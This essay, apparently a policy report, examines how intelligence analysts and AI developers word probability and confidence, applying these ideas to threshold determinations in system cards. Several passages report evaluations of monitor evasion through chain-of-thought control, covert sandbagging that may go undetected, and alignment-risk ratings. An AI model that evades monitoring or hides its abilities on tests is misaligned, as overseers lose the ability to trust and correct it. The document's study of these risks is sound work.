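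Jeffrey Friedman and Richard Zeckhauser, who study decision-making under uncertainty, describe confidence in a similar way. An analyst can be highly confident that a coin has a one in two chance of landing heads, because a closer look at the coin would be unlikely to change the figure. *Assessing Uncertainty in Intelligence* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2012) also considers an analyst judging whether Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, would lose power that year. The analyst might put the chance at 50% after studying extensive evidence on both sides, or after seeing very little information. In the second case, another report could change the estimate dramatically, and policymakers might prefer to wait for it.

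The Beta distribution suits questions about how often something happens. But whether a model can do something at all is a single fact, and how far an assessor's estimate would move depends on the kind of evidence that comes next. An assessor who reports low confidence should therefore name the test or information that would change the estimate. Similarly, under ICD 203, analysts should, where appropriate, identify indicators that would make a major judgement more or less uncertain.

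### Confidence levels in US intelligence

A 2007 National Intelligence Estimate on Iran's nuclear programme defined likelihood and confidence separately in its opening pages, but the analysts used "confidence" 19 times in the key judgements to convey how likely a statement was to be true. For example, they judged "with high confidence" that Iran had halted its weapons programme in 2003, but gave no probability. Friedman and Zeckhauser found no judgement in the estimate with both a likelihood and a confidence level. The analysts seemed to use confidence for events that had already happened and words such as "probably" for future events.

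The same estimate described Iran as unlikely to enrich enough uranium for a weapon by 2013. Friedman and Zeckhauser point out that "unlikely" could mean 10 per cent or 40 per cent, and that analysts could hold either figure with low or high confidence. A policymaker might respond differently to each of the four combinations, but the estimate's wording did not distinguish between them.

In 2019 researchers at the US National Intelligence University wrote a paper on whether the intelligence agencies should use confidence levels at all, which ODNI (2024) released under freedom-of-information law. The researchers mainly complained that nobody had properly defined the levels. The agencies agreed on high, moderate and low but not on how to choose between them. All of them gave most weight to the quality of the sources, and some also considered the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question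 or the risk of deception. The researchers also noted that the same factors matter equally for a probability and for the confidence in it, which makes the two hard to separate.

The confusion between confidence and probability was old. Kent's essay on probability words did not discuss confidence. The 1976 trial of percentages kept the two separate, but its readers disliked the letter grades for sources. In 1984 one intelligence committee produced a "Confidence Level Table" that actually matched likelihood expressions to probability ranges.

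Senior readers had trouble too, particularly when an analyst put a likelihood and a confidence level in one sentence. Robert Cardillo, a deputy director of national intelligence, told analysts in 2013 to explain them separately, and the rule became part of ICD 203 in 2015. The researchers say the rule did not end the confusion. They also thought analysts appeared to choose "moderate" by default for most reports. They give no figures, but this would not be surprising, because the middle of an undefined scale is the easiest to defend.

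The researchers set out four options and asked their readers to choose:

- Reinforce: keep confidence levels, and have the agencies agree on clear definitions and test them before adopting them
- Refine: keep the levels but rebuild the concept behind them
- Replace: find another way to measure and convey uncertainty
- Do nothing

Reinforcing the levels makes sense only if the underlying idea is sound. The researchers suspected that it was not, because a tool from statistics might not suit judgements that rest mostly on qualitative evidence. They did not settle on any of the four options in their paper.

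### Can an assessor be almost certain with low confidence?

The university's researchers thought some pairs of probability and confidence were nonsensical. In their example, taken from an earlier paper in the same series, analysts judge that the fictional country of Sylvania will "almost certainly" invade its neighbour tomorrow, but have low confidence in this judgement.

Friedman and Zeckhauser describe a real judgement of this kind in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making*. In 2007, CIA director Michael Hayden briefed President George W. Bush on a suspected nuclear reactor at al-Kibar in Syria. Hayden recalls that he had no doubt the reactor belonged to a weapons programme, but his analysts could not find the programme's other parts, such as a plant for reprocessing fuel, so he gave Bush the judgement with low confidence. Bush replied that his policy of pre-emption required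 an imminent threat, and decided not to strike.

Hayden's two statements are compatible if his certainty came mostly from general knowledge of what such reactors are for and little from evidence about this one. Similarly, an assessor of AI systems might be 95 per cent sure that an untested model can write working malware because every recent model of its size could, while having hardly any evidence about the model itself.

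The al-Kibar case also reveals a problem with defining confidence as how far an estimate would move. A strong prior belief is hard to shift, so Hayden's estimate might have changed little in response to another report. It would then deserve high confidence for its stability and low confidence for its evidence. Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that analysts should stop combining such things in one rating, and they separate three:

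- Reliability of available evidence: how far the judgement rests on evidence about the case and not on prior assumptions
- Range of reasonable opinion: how widely plausible estimates differ
- Responsiveness to new information: how far the estimate might change with the time and resources available

The hunt for Osama bin Laden shows that the strength of the evidence, the extent of disagreement and the value of waiting for more information can vary separately. When President Obama asked his advisers how likely it was that bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, the head of the CIA's bin Laden team said 95 per cent and its deputy director, Michael Morell, said 60 per cent. Obama first asked for more intelligence. By the spring of 2011 the agencies had run out of practical ways to get it, and the risk that the people in the compound would leave was growing. The evidence was still circumstantial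 and the advisers still disagreed, but waiting no longer offered much, and Obama ordered the raid.

At al-Kibar, waiting was still useful because the reactor was years away from producing weapons-grade material and there were other ways to learn about it. Even Friedman and Zeckhauser have trouble rating the evidence in this case. They first write that analysts had no reliable evidence for their claim about the site, and later that the evidence was more reliable than in the bin Laden case.

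The two researchers tested whether officials notice these distinctions by giving three scenarios to 223 national security professionals at the US National War College. In one, analysts put the chance that rebels were holding hostages in a compound at either 60 or 75 per cent. The researchers also told participants whether the analysts had much reliable evidence, whether they disagreed, and whether further investigation could change their assessment.

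All three descriptions affected the answers. Officials were more willing to delay when more investigation could change the assessment. Disagreement among the analysts then made no real difference. When more investigation was unlikely to help, disagreement raised support for delay from 4.3 to 5.0 on a seven-point scale. The effect of reliable evidence on support for acting fell just short of statistical significance.

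In a second experiment, 1,000 people without special training forecast political events and rated their confidence in each of the three ways. They gave all three the same rating only 17 per cent of the time. For Hillary Clinton's chances in the 2016 election, they tended to say that there was plenty of evidence and that their estimate was unlikely to change, but also that there was a lot of room for reasonable disagreement.

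These results are good evidence that people can tell the three ideas apart when someone spells them out. The War College officials read plain sentences such as "they have little reliable evidence", so the experiment doesn't show how they would have interpreted "low confidence". The researchers also didn't check whether forecasts that people rated as stable changed less than others.

An assessor of an AI system could use this approach without adopting a new scale. They might report an estimate of 10 per cent and explain that it is based on ten test runs, that the evaluators' figures ranged from 3 to 25 per cent, and that a planned test against a live security team could raise it substantially. The UK's supporting statements could include most of this information. The UK's three criteria do not mention disagreement among experts, whereas the IPCC's grid has a separate axis for agreement.

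### Belief, Plausibility and ignorance

Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), would go further and supplement the probability with other numbers. He thinks a single probability hides how much an expert doesn't know, particularly about AI catastrophes, which have no track record. He recommends Dempster–Shafer theory, a branch of mathematics that measures the evidence for a claim and the evidence against it separately.

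In this theory, *Belief* is the strength of the evidence for a claim, and *Plausibility* is 100 per cent minus the strength of the evidence against it. The two differ because some of the evidence is missing. If a witness who is reliable 80 per cent of the time accuses a suspect, Lohn assigns 80 per cent Belief to the suspect's guilt. The other 20 per cent is not evidence of innocence, because an unreliable witness tells us nothing either way.

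Lohn writes an expert's position as three numbers that add up to one: certainty that the event will happen (C), certainty that it will not (N), and ignorance (I). For his die, with one star, two blanks and three hidden faces, the triplet for rolling a star is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Belief is C, or 1/6. Plausibility is 1 − N, or 4/6, because all three hidden faces could have stars.

Lohn turns a triplet into a probability with the formula p = C / (C + N). For the die, this gives (1/6) / (3/6), or 0.33. The formula leaves out ignorance, which amounts to assuming that the hidden faces have stars as often as the visible ones do. Other assumptions are just as reasonable. Splitting the ignorance evenly between the two outcomes gives 1/6 + 3/12, or 0.42, as if each hidden face had a 50 per cent chance of a star. Dividing the plausibility of a star (4/6) by the sum of the plausibilities of a star and no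 star (4/6 + 5/6) gives 4/9, or 0.44.

The same triplet therefore yields a probability of 0.33, 0.42 or 0.44, and the analyst cannot tell from the triplet which to use. In a footnote, Lohn compares ignorance to a prior probability of 0.5, but giving the hidden faces that probability yields 0.42, while his formula produces 0.33.

The formula works worst when there is no evidence on one side. Suppose an assessor has one weak hint that a model can design a pathogen and no evidence that it cannot. The triplet might be [0.01, 0, 0.99], which the formula turns into a probability of 100 per cent. With no evidence at all, the formula divides zero by zero.

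### The 250-fold gap

Lohn applies his triplets to a disagreement reported in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), in which Rosenberg, Karger, Morris and colleagues compared forecasters who were concerned about AI with sceptics. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI at 25 per cent, 250 times the sceptics' estimate of 0.1 per cent.

Lohn shows that both groups could still have the same Belief in catastrophe. The sceptics might hold the triplet [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the concerned group [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. His formula then gives the probabilities that the two groups stated. On these numbers, they would agree about the evidence for a catastrophe but disagree about how much evidence there is against it.

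Lohn does not claim that the groups really held these views. The study suggests that their Beliefs differed, because the concerned forecasters gave weight to the precedent of more intelligent species driving others extinct, while the sceptics thought that sweeping changes tend to be slow. The two groups may also have treated ignorance differently, since the concerned group was more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps. Nobody asked the forecasters for the numbers that would show whether they differed in their Beliefs, their treatment of ignorance, or both.

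The example also depends on Lohn's formula. If ignorance is split evenly, the sceptics' triplet gives a probability of 25 per cent and the concerned group's gives 50 per cent, so the 250-fold gap shrinks to a twofold one. A sceptic who splits ignorance evenly and still says 0.1 per cent must have almost no ignorance. An analyst would therefore have to ask how each expert treats ignorance before comparing their triplets with their stated probabilities.

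### Combining two experts

Dempster–Shafer theory also provides rules for combining the views of independent experts. In Lohn's example, expert A is 15 per cent confident that a catastrophe will happen and expert B is 20 per cent confident. The analyst first has to decide whether the remaining 85 and 80 per cent represent ignorance or certainty that there will be no catastrophe.

Suppose they are certainty. The experts' triplets are then [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.20, 0.80, 0], and the analyst multiplies their numbers together:

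- Both expect a catastrophe: 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03
- Both expect none: 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68
- They conflict: (0.15 × 0.80) + (0.85 × 0.20) = 0.29

Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, which gives [0.03, 0.68, 0.29]. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and divides the other numbers by 1 − 0.29 so that they add up to one again, which gives [0.042, 0.958, 0].

When an expert is partly ignorant, the analyst multiplies that part too and uses the other expert's view for it. The table gives Lohn's results for three interpretations of the same two experts. In the last row, the analyst considers each expert only 30 per cent reliable and counts the remaining 70 per cent as ignorance.

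| What the remainder means | Expert A | Expert B | Dempster's rule | Yager's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | [0.15, 0, 0.85] | [0.20, 0, 0.80] | [0.32, 0, 0.68] | [0.32, 0, 0.68] |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | [0.15, 0.85, 0] | [0.20, 0.80, 0] | [0.042, 0.958, 0] | [0.03, 0.68, 0.29] |
| Certainty of no catastrophe, from experts who are 30 per cent reliable | [0.045, 0.255, 0.70] | [0.06, 0.24, 0.70] | [0.078, 0.419, 0.503] | [0.076, 0.408, 0.516] |

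The combined Belief in catastrophe ranges from 3 to 32 per cent, although the experts gave the same two figures each time. Most of this range comes from different interpretations of what the experts meant, and very little comes from the choice of combination rule. An analyst would learn more by asking the experts about the remainder than by comparing the rules.

The rules can also produce strange results when experts conflict sharply. Lohn acknowledges this and cites the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh. In Zadeh's best-known example, two doctors examine the same patient. One is 99 per cent sure of meningitis, the other is 99 per cent sure of concussion, and each gives a brain tumour a 1 per cent chance. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and makes the tumour certain, though both doctors thought it very unlikely. Yager's rule assigns almost all the weight to ignorance, which seems more sensible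 here.

Both rules assume that the experts have independent evidence. People who assess AI often read the same test results and papers, so multiplying their views counts the same evidence more than once. If ten experts read one paper and each reached the triplet [0.15, 0, 0.85], either rule would give a combined Belief of 80 per cent from that single paper.

Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling, which resembles averaging, for experts who have interpreted the same evidence differently. For two experts, the analyst multiplies each pair of corresponding numbers, takes the square root of each product, and rescales the results to add up to one. For the experts in the last row of the table, this gives [0.052, 0.248, 0.70], which lies between their two views. If ten experts gave identical triplets, the pooled result would be the same triplet. In practice, assessors share only some of their evidence,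 so neither method fits exactly.

### Are Belief and Plausibility limits on a probability?

Citing Judea Pearl, a computer scientist and frequent critic of the theory, Lohn warns that a Belief of 32 per cent and a Plausibility of 100 per cent do not always mean that the probability lies between those figures. Many readers would assume that it does.

The first row of the table shows why. Suppose expert A means that the probability of a catastrophe is at least 15 per cent and expert B that it is at least 20 per cent. The combined Belief is 32 per cent, because the rules treat the two views as separate pieces of evidence that reinforce each other. An official who took 32 per cent as the minimum probability would exclude a probability of 25 per cent, which is consistent with both experts' views.

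Lohn answers doubts about accuracy by saying that his main purpose is to help experts and policymakers think and communicate more clearly about risk, rather than to measure it. He concedes that Belief and Plausibility, like probabilities, are attempts to "quantify the unknowable". They might be less accurate than probabilities, because analysts have more practice with the latter. He also notes that Pearl, despite criticising Belief and Plausibility, considers them a rich language for describing evidence and close to how people summarise what they observe.

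Lohn offers no experiment on whether readers understand the new terms, which is the important question if the aim is to communicate. He thinks it an advantage that people already use "belief" and "plausibility" in conversation, but they also use "likely", and most readers do not interpret that word as the official scales define it. Someone who hears that a catastrophe has a Plausibility of 99.7 per cent may well conclude that it is almost certain, when the figure means only that there is hardly any evidence against it. A model that nobody has tested has a Plausibility of 100 per cent for every dangerous capability, so the number cannot help an assessor decide which capability to test first.

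Lohn recommends that policymakers keep asking for a probability, and then ask how strong the evidence is for the event and how strong it is against it. An assessor can answer both questions in ordinary sentences, without any of this arithmetic. For example, "We have seen no sign that the model can do this, but we have run only one test" gives a reader information that "10 per cent, low confidence" leaves out.

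## How do AI developers and evaluators word their judgements today?

OpenAI and Anthropic publish *threshold determinations*, which are findings on whether a model has reached a capability level named in the company's safety policy. They rarely give a probability that one of their models has a dangerous capability. OpenAI's safety policy is the Preparedness Framework, whose levels include High and Critical. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy. The determinations appear mainly in system cards, the documents on testing and safeguards that developers publish when they release a model.

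A company's determination about a model also settles which safeguards the model needs. The wording may therefore describe what the company believes, what it has decided to do, or both, and readers often cannot tell which.

### Four forms of determination

Recent determinations take four forms:

- Reached: OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes Astra as its "first model to reach the Critical level of cybersecurity capability".
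- Not reached: in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the company finds that the model "does not cross the CB-2 threshold", which concerns novel chemical and biological weapons.
- Cannot be ruled out: in August, before it had finished testing Astra, OpenAI wrote that "we cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities", in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).
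- Treated as reached for precaution: Anthropic handles Opus 5 as if it had CB-1 capabilities, meaning that it could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use a known type of chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic finds it hard to be fully confident that any model passes this threshold, but Opus 5 is more capable than earlier models that it had "conservatively treated" the same way.

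The companies sometimes mix these forms. In the opening of the Astra card's chapter on dangerous capabilities, OpenAI states that Astra "reaches" the High level in biology and chemistry. In the detailed section that follows, OpenAI says only that it is treating Astra as High as a precaution. A reader who stopped at the opening would think OpenAI had established that Astra has the capability.

Anthropic changed its wording for CB-1 twice in two months. In July it treated Opus 5 as having the capability. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published on 1 September, it wrote "we judge that the model has CB-1 capabilities". Three weeks later, in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, it returned to "we treat". The summaries do not explain the change. Anthropic may have had stronger evidence about Fable 5.1, or different people may have drafted the summaries.

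"Not reached" has a different weakness, because the developer can change the threshold. According to *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic reworded the definition of CB-2 in a way that made the threshold harder to reach, but called the change a clarification. If so, the finding that Opus 4.8 falls short of the new threshold doesn't show whether it reaches the old one. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists updated thresholds for novel weapons and automated AI research. Successive findings of "not crossed" may therefore refer to different thresholds.

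Readers also cannot tell from a plain "not reached" how close the model is to the threshold. Anthropic found that Opus 5.5 cannot automate its research. One reason it gives is that AI has not produced a sustained doubling in the company's pace of development. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, later estimated that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly up to 3. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the newsletter writer thezvi cites this estimate to object to another "not reached" finding, for Claude Mythos 5.2. METR's figure concerned a different internal model, which thezvi considers reasonably close in capability, so it does not refute Anthropic's finding. But readers would learn more from "about 1.9, possibly 3" than from "below 2".

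### From "cannot rule out" to "reached"

OpenAI changed its wording on Astra's cyber capabilities several times in four weeks. Under its framework, a model reaches the Critical level if it can find previously unknown flaws (zero-days) and build working exploits of every severity for them "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention. A model also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out a complete and novel attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal.

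On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on internal evaluations over the previous few days and experts' assessments. It published no scores and did not describe the tests. Its announced response included pausing any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) used slightly different wording, referring to "preliminary evidence" that Astra "may meet" the threshold.

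By 1 September OpenAI had reached a conclusion, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) says "We now believe Astra meets the Critical cybersecurity capability threshold". This time it published evidence, including Astra's score of 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into exploits. OpenAI suspected that Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built another test from 20 flaws disclosed more recently in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra did much better on it than the older GPT-5.6 Sol and used two zero-days (previously unknown flaws) along the way. In separate work supervised by experts, Astra broke out of a hardened browser's protections and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

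The system card, published two days later, adds details that both strengthen and weaken the case. Astra's first successful attack on the browser took 29 hours, but the experts then found that the browser version it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the public release. OpenAI asked Astra to adapt its exploit to the public release, which took another 12 hours. The experts were not allowed to give Astra ideas or steer its research.

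The card also includes results from Irregular, an outside security company. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

This is good evidence that Astra can do the kind of thing the first condition describes. The conclusion that it can do so in "many" critical systems is an inference from a browser, an operating system and a set of benchmarks. OpenAI sensibly withheld the products' names to protect unpatched systems, but this means outsiders can't judge how hard the targets were. Irregular may also have meant something stricter by "fully hardened" than OpenAI meant by "hardened", in which case the two findings are compatible.

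OpenAI's public summary is simpler than the threshold itself. The *Safety overview* (2026) says that reaching the Critical level means Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws "across many well-protected systems". This description leaves out the threshold's words "critical" and "of all severity levels". A bank's website could be well protected without being a critical system in the framework's sense, so someone who read only the summary would have a less precise idea of what OpenAI had found.

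The strength of the claim also varies. In the same card, OpenAI writes both "we determined that Astra reaches" and "we believe that Astra meets". On Kent's list, "we believe" meant only "probable", but most readers would probably take "reaches" as close to certain.

### What does "cannot rule out" assert?

Taken literally, "we cannot rule out that Astra is Critical" means only that the probability is above zero, so it would be true whether the probability was 1 per cent or 99 per cent. It would also be true of a model that nobody had tested. In Lohn's terms, the sentence is about Plausibility, not Belief. It means that the evidence against the capability is inconclusive, however strong or weak the evidence for it is.

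OpenAI said Astra's performance was "strong enough" that the company could no longer rule out the Critical level, which it had not assigned to any earlier model. This implied that some of the evidence against the capability no longer held, but OpenAI did not say how much remained or whether it thought Astra more likely than not to have the capability.

Readers could fill that gap differently depending on their background. In US intelligence estimates after the Iraq failure, "we cannot rule out" marked an event as unlikely but serious enough to mention. A former intelligence official might have read the August announcement that way, then learned 25 days later that OpenAI considered the threshold met. Almost no later finding, including this one, could show that the announcement was wrong, so readers learn little from the phrase.

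The phrase does have a proper use in describing what a test can show. Some tests are much easier than the dangerous task, so a model that fails them almost certainly lacks the capability, but a model that passes may or may not have it. Anthropic used to rely on a set of such "rule-out" tasks for automated AI research. Opus 5 beat the top human performance thresholds on all but two of them, and Anthropic acknowledges that the set is no longer evidence that the model falls short of the company's risk thresholds.

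That result could accurately be summarized as "these tests cannot rule out the capability." Anthropic still concluded that Opus 5 does not cross the threshold, because its staff had used the model extensively in their daily work and found it far from able to replace senior researchers. An assessor who writes "cannot rule out" should therefore specify whether one set of tests is no longer useful or whether all the evidence together leaves the question open.

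An estimate would have made the August announcement more useful. OpenAI could have written, for example, that it thought the chance was between 30 and 70 per cent, and that an attack on the public release of a major browser would do most to settle the question. If it had no idea of the odds, it could have said so.

### Why a precautionary label is a decision

A developer that treats a model as dangerous does not have to think that it probably is. The choice also depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes. Suppose that the model has the capability with probability *p*. Leaving off the safeguards costs *U* if the model has the capability, and imposing them costs *O* if it does not. Precaution has the lower expected cost when:

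*p* × *U* > (1 − *p*) × *O*

Rearranging gives *p* > *O* / (*O* + *U*). If under-protecting is 20 times as bad as over-protecting (*U* = 20, *O* = 1), the cut-off is 1/21, or about 5 per cent. At a probability of 10 per cent, leaving the safeguards off has an expected loss of 0.1 × 20 = 2 units, and imposing them has an expected loss of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 units. At 3 per cent the figures are 0.6 and 0.97, so the developer should leave them off.

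The cut-off depends heavily on how much worse under-protecting is than over-protecting. It is about 17 per cent if under-protecting is five times as bad, and about 0.1 per cent if it is a thousand times as bad. A label such as "treated as High" means that the developer's probability is above its cut-off. Unless the developer also publishes the cut-off or how it weighs the two errors, readers cannot tell whether that probability is 1 per cent or 90 per cent.

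The formula assumes the safeguards work perfectly. If they prevented only half the harm, the benefit of imposing them would fall from 20 units to 10 and the cut-off would rise to 1/11, or about 9 per cent. The assumption matters in practice because Anthropic describes the catastrophic risk from known chemical and biological weapons as low "but still not negligible" even with its safeguards in place.

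Over-protecting also has drawbacks. OpenAI warns that its extra checks on Astra can slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity, and Anthropic expects its filters on Fable 5.1 to block some harmless requests. But once a company has built safeguards for one model, applying them to the next takes less effort, which lowers the cut-off for using them. Under its risk process, Anthropic considers the exact answer about a threshold "less consequential" when the necessary protections are already in place, and may discuss it in less detail. That is reasonable for deciding how to release a model, but less helpful to a government that wants to know what the model can do.

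Developers can also apply precaution earlier, when they score the tests. OpenAI based its precautionary label for Astra in biology on four tests of laboratory knowledge, and Astra scored above the threshold on three of them. Astra refused many of the questions, and OpenAI counted each refusal as a correct answer to get an upper bound on what the model knows. On a test of hands-on knowledge that experts rarely write down, Astra scored 63 per cent without this adjustment and 90 per cent with it, against a threshold of 80 per cent. Without the adjustment, Astra would have scored above the threshold on only two of the four tests.

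Counting refusals this way is defensible, since someone might get round them. But OpenAI then applied a precautionary label to a result that already included a precautionary assumption, so readers can't tell from the label what OpenAI's best estimate of Astra's ability is, as opposed to its upper bound. OpenAI did publish the scores with and without the adjustment, so readers can at least see how much it contributed.

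### "Very low" and "low"

Developers also rate risk in words. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 taking harmful actions of its own that led to a later catastrophe was "very low but not negligible". In July it rated Opus 5's alignment risk, meaning the risk of serious harm enabled by a model's misaligned actions, as very low but higher than for models before Claude Mythos Preview. In its August Risk Report it raised the rating from "very low" to "low". It kept the new rating for Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 in September. Thezvi reports that it also did so for Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic launched on 9 November, according to Exame's *Do fim do mundo ao próximo Claude* (2026).

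In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic explains which outcomes its alignment risk rating covers but gives no probability for "very low". The cards for Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 refer to the August Risk Report, which has a section of definitions, so a reader would have to look there for a scale. From the cards alone, a reader cannot tell whether "low" means one chance in a hundred or one in a million. The comparison with earlier models is more informative than the rating, because it shows that the risk had already risen once while the rating stayed at "very low".

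Anthropic attributes the change to "increased uncertainty" after it disclosed incidents involving its models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations. Greater uncertainty can legitimately raise an estimate of risk, even though likelihood and confidence are different things. Suppose an assessor is 99 per cent sure that the chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 1,000, but allows a 1 per cent chance that they have misunderstood the model and the true figure is 1 in 10. The overall risk is about 0.2 per cent. If the incidents raise the chance of such a misunderstanding to 5 per cent, the overall risk triples to about 0.6 per cent, although the assessor still thinks 1 in 1,000 is the most likely figure. Anthropic may have reasoned in this way, or it may simply have raised its main estimate. The right response depends on which it did, because further investigation could bring the risk back down only if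 the increase came mostly from ignorance.

In the headings of its Risk Report, Anthropic also uses "low" for two different quantities, risk and "expected harm". Expected harm depends on both how likely an outcome is and how bad it would be, so an unlikely catastrophe and a frequent nuisance could have the same expected harm.

The Risk Report grades other claims with words that sound like points on a probability scale. It says it is "very unlikely" that a model has severe misalignment that runs through all of its behaviour and is still unknown to Anthropic. Four supporting claims are weaker. Experience with earlier models and the company's alignment assessment each suggest that such misalignment is "unlikely", while experiments with deliberately harmful training and a review of the actual training each make it "somewhat unlikely".

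Four weak lines of evidence can together support a strong conclusion, but only if they are independent. Suppose that, for someone who started at even odds, two of them would each imply a probability of 30 per cent ("unlikely") and the other two 40 per cent ("somewhat unlikely"). Multiplying the odds gives 3/7 × 2/3 × 2/3 × 3/7, or about 0.08, which is a probability of 7.5 per cent. On the US intelligence scale this is "very unlikely". If the four lines of evidence overlapped completely, the probability would stay at about 30 per cent, which is "unlikely". These numbers are only an illustration, but a reader needs some numbers, and a view on how far the evidence overlaps, to check whether the conclusion follows.

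Agreement on a rating is also hard to interpret without a scale. According to a heading in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the report's methodology but affirmed that the risk is low. The members of Kent's board also agreed on "serious possibility", but they had different odds in mind.

### Four determinations against the intelligence standard

ICD 203, a directive for US intelligence analysts, also provides a useful check on AI companies' judgements. It requires analysts to state the likelihood and basis of a judgement, distinguish assumptions from evidence and, where appropriate, identify what would change the judgement. The table applies these requirements to four of the determinations.

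| Determination | Likelihood | Basis | Main assumption | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, Critical in cyber (7 August) | "Cannot rule out" | Internal evaluations and expert assessments, without scores | None stated | Further testing, without details |
| Astra, High in biology | None; treated as High | Three of four tests above their thresholds | Laboratory skill is a main obstacle for novices | Studies of how much the model helps people in a laboratory |
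| Opus 5, CB-2 not crossed | None; stated as fact | Automated tests and a few longer experiments | Weaknesses in those experiments also limit weapons work | Nothing specific |
| Opus 5, automated AI research threshold not crossed | None; "not close" to replacing researchers | Daily use by staff, a capability index and partly unpublished measures | A large jump would show in how much staff use the model | Much greater use inside the company |

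The biology determination for Astra meets the standard best, lacking only a probability. OpenAI presents the importance of laboratory skill as a hypothesis, gives the scores and thresholds, and adds that laboratory studies may change its conclusion.

The CB-2 determination for Opus 5 is the most confident of the four, but the deciding evidence was thin. Opus 5 performed about as well as the earlier Claude Mythos 5 on Anthropic's automated tests, and slightly better on some. Anthropic judged it weaker overall mainly because of an experiment that gave each model 24 hours and $10,000 to design 30 proteins that would bind to one muscle-regulating protein but not to a near-identical one. Mythos 5 produced all 30 designs. One run of Opus 5 dropped part of the goal and produced 17 unranked designs, and another produced none because the model kept getting stuck checking its own work.

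The comparison used one run of Mythos 5 and two of an early version of Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledges that it has not repeated the experiment at scale. It did not run expert red-teaming, in which specialists probe a model for dangerous abilities, or trials with human participants, because it did not think Opus 5 advanced the frontier. The conclusion may well be right, but under the directive an analyst would have had to state the probability in one sentence and explain in another that confidence was limited because the comparison rested on three runs.

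Anthropic came closer to this with Fable 5.1. It judged that the model falls short of CB-2 and added that "we hold this judgment with some uncertainty". This is honest, but readers must guess whether the uncertainty comes from the tests, the definition of the threshold or disagreement among the staff.

OpenAI's "not reached" findings also leave out a relevant caveat. OpenAI concluded that Astra is below the High level for AI self-improvement, and it notes that its evaluations give only a lower bound on what a model can do. In a different chapter, it reports that if Astra tried to underperform on tests covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". OpenAI found this by instructing the model to hide its ability, so the result is not evidence that Astra did so in the capability tests. But treating a low score as evidence of low ability still assumes that Astra was not hiding its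 ability, and that assumption belongs beside the determination.

### How outside evaluators word their findings

Evaluators without a safety policy of their own have no threshold to declare, and their wording tends to stay closer to what they observed. Irregular, for example, stated that it saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Its tests could not have supported the much stronger claim that Astra cannot attack such targets.

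In its contribution to the Astra card, AISI goes further and states what it is not claiming. AISI studied whether Astra could avoid detection by monitors that read its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Astra followed instructions about the content of its reasoning in 93 per cent of samples, compared with 48 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. It could also solve much harder mathematics problems without writing out any reasoning.

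AISI concluded that Astra has capabilities that "could enable it to evade monitoring". In its next sentence, AISI removed most of the ambiguity that Kent noticed in "could" by stating, as OpenAI reports it, that it did not directly test whether Astra evades monitors and makes no claim about how well monitors work on Astra overall. AISI also said that it had limited time, had not completed the tests in which Astra acts as an agent, and might have overestimated Astra's mathematical ability because of contamination.

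SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, was similarly careful with a result that could have sounded alarming. It tested whether Astra could design DNA fragments that would get past suppliers' screening for dangerous orders. A version of Astra without safeguards gave the first answer SecureBio had seen that earned full marks on both criteria. SecureBio's experts then found problems with the answer's efficiency and reliability, and left open whether it would work in practice.

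This kind of wording is easier to check than a threshold determination, but it leaves more work to the reader. An official who has to decide whether Astra can defeat monitoring can learn from AISI which skills Astra has, but must look elsewhere for the probability that those skills are enough.

### What the rules ask developers to say

Anthropic says its compliance framework covers California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The EU code has stricter requirements on uncertainty. Developers who sign it agree to estimate the probability and severity of harm, in numbers or in words, and to include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for the possibility that tests failed to bring out a model's full ability, that the model will improve after the assessment, and that safeguards will fail.

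Signatories also send the EU's AI Office a report on each model. The report must justify the decision to proceed and describe foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. This is close to the intelligence directive's request for indicators that would change a judgement. The full reports are not public. The code also does not tie words such as "low" to a common scale, so two developers could both comply while using the word for very different probabilities.

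California's law requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, along with the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It does not prescribe probabilities or confidence levels, but it forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith. A cautious lawyer might therefore prefer phrases that can hardly turn out false, such as "cannot rule out", to estimates that could be wrong.

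## How should disagreement among assessors be published?

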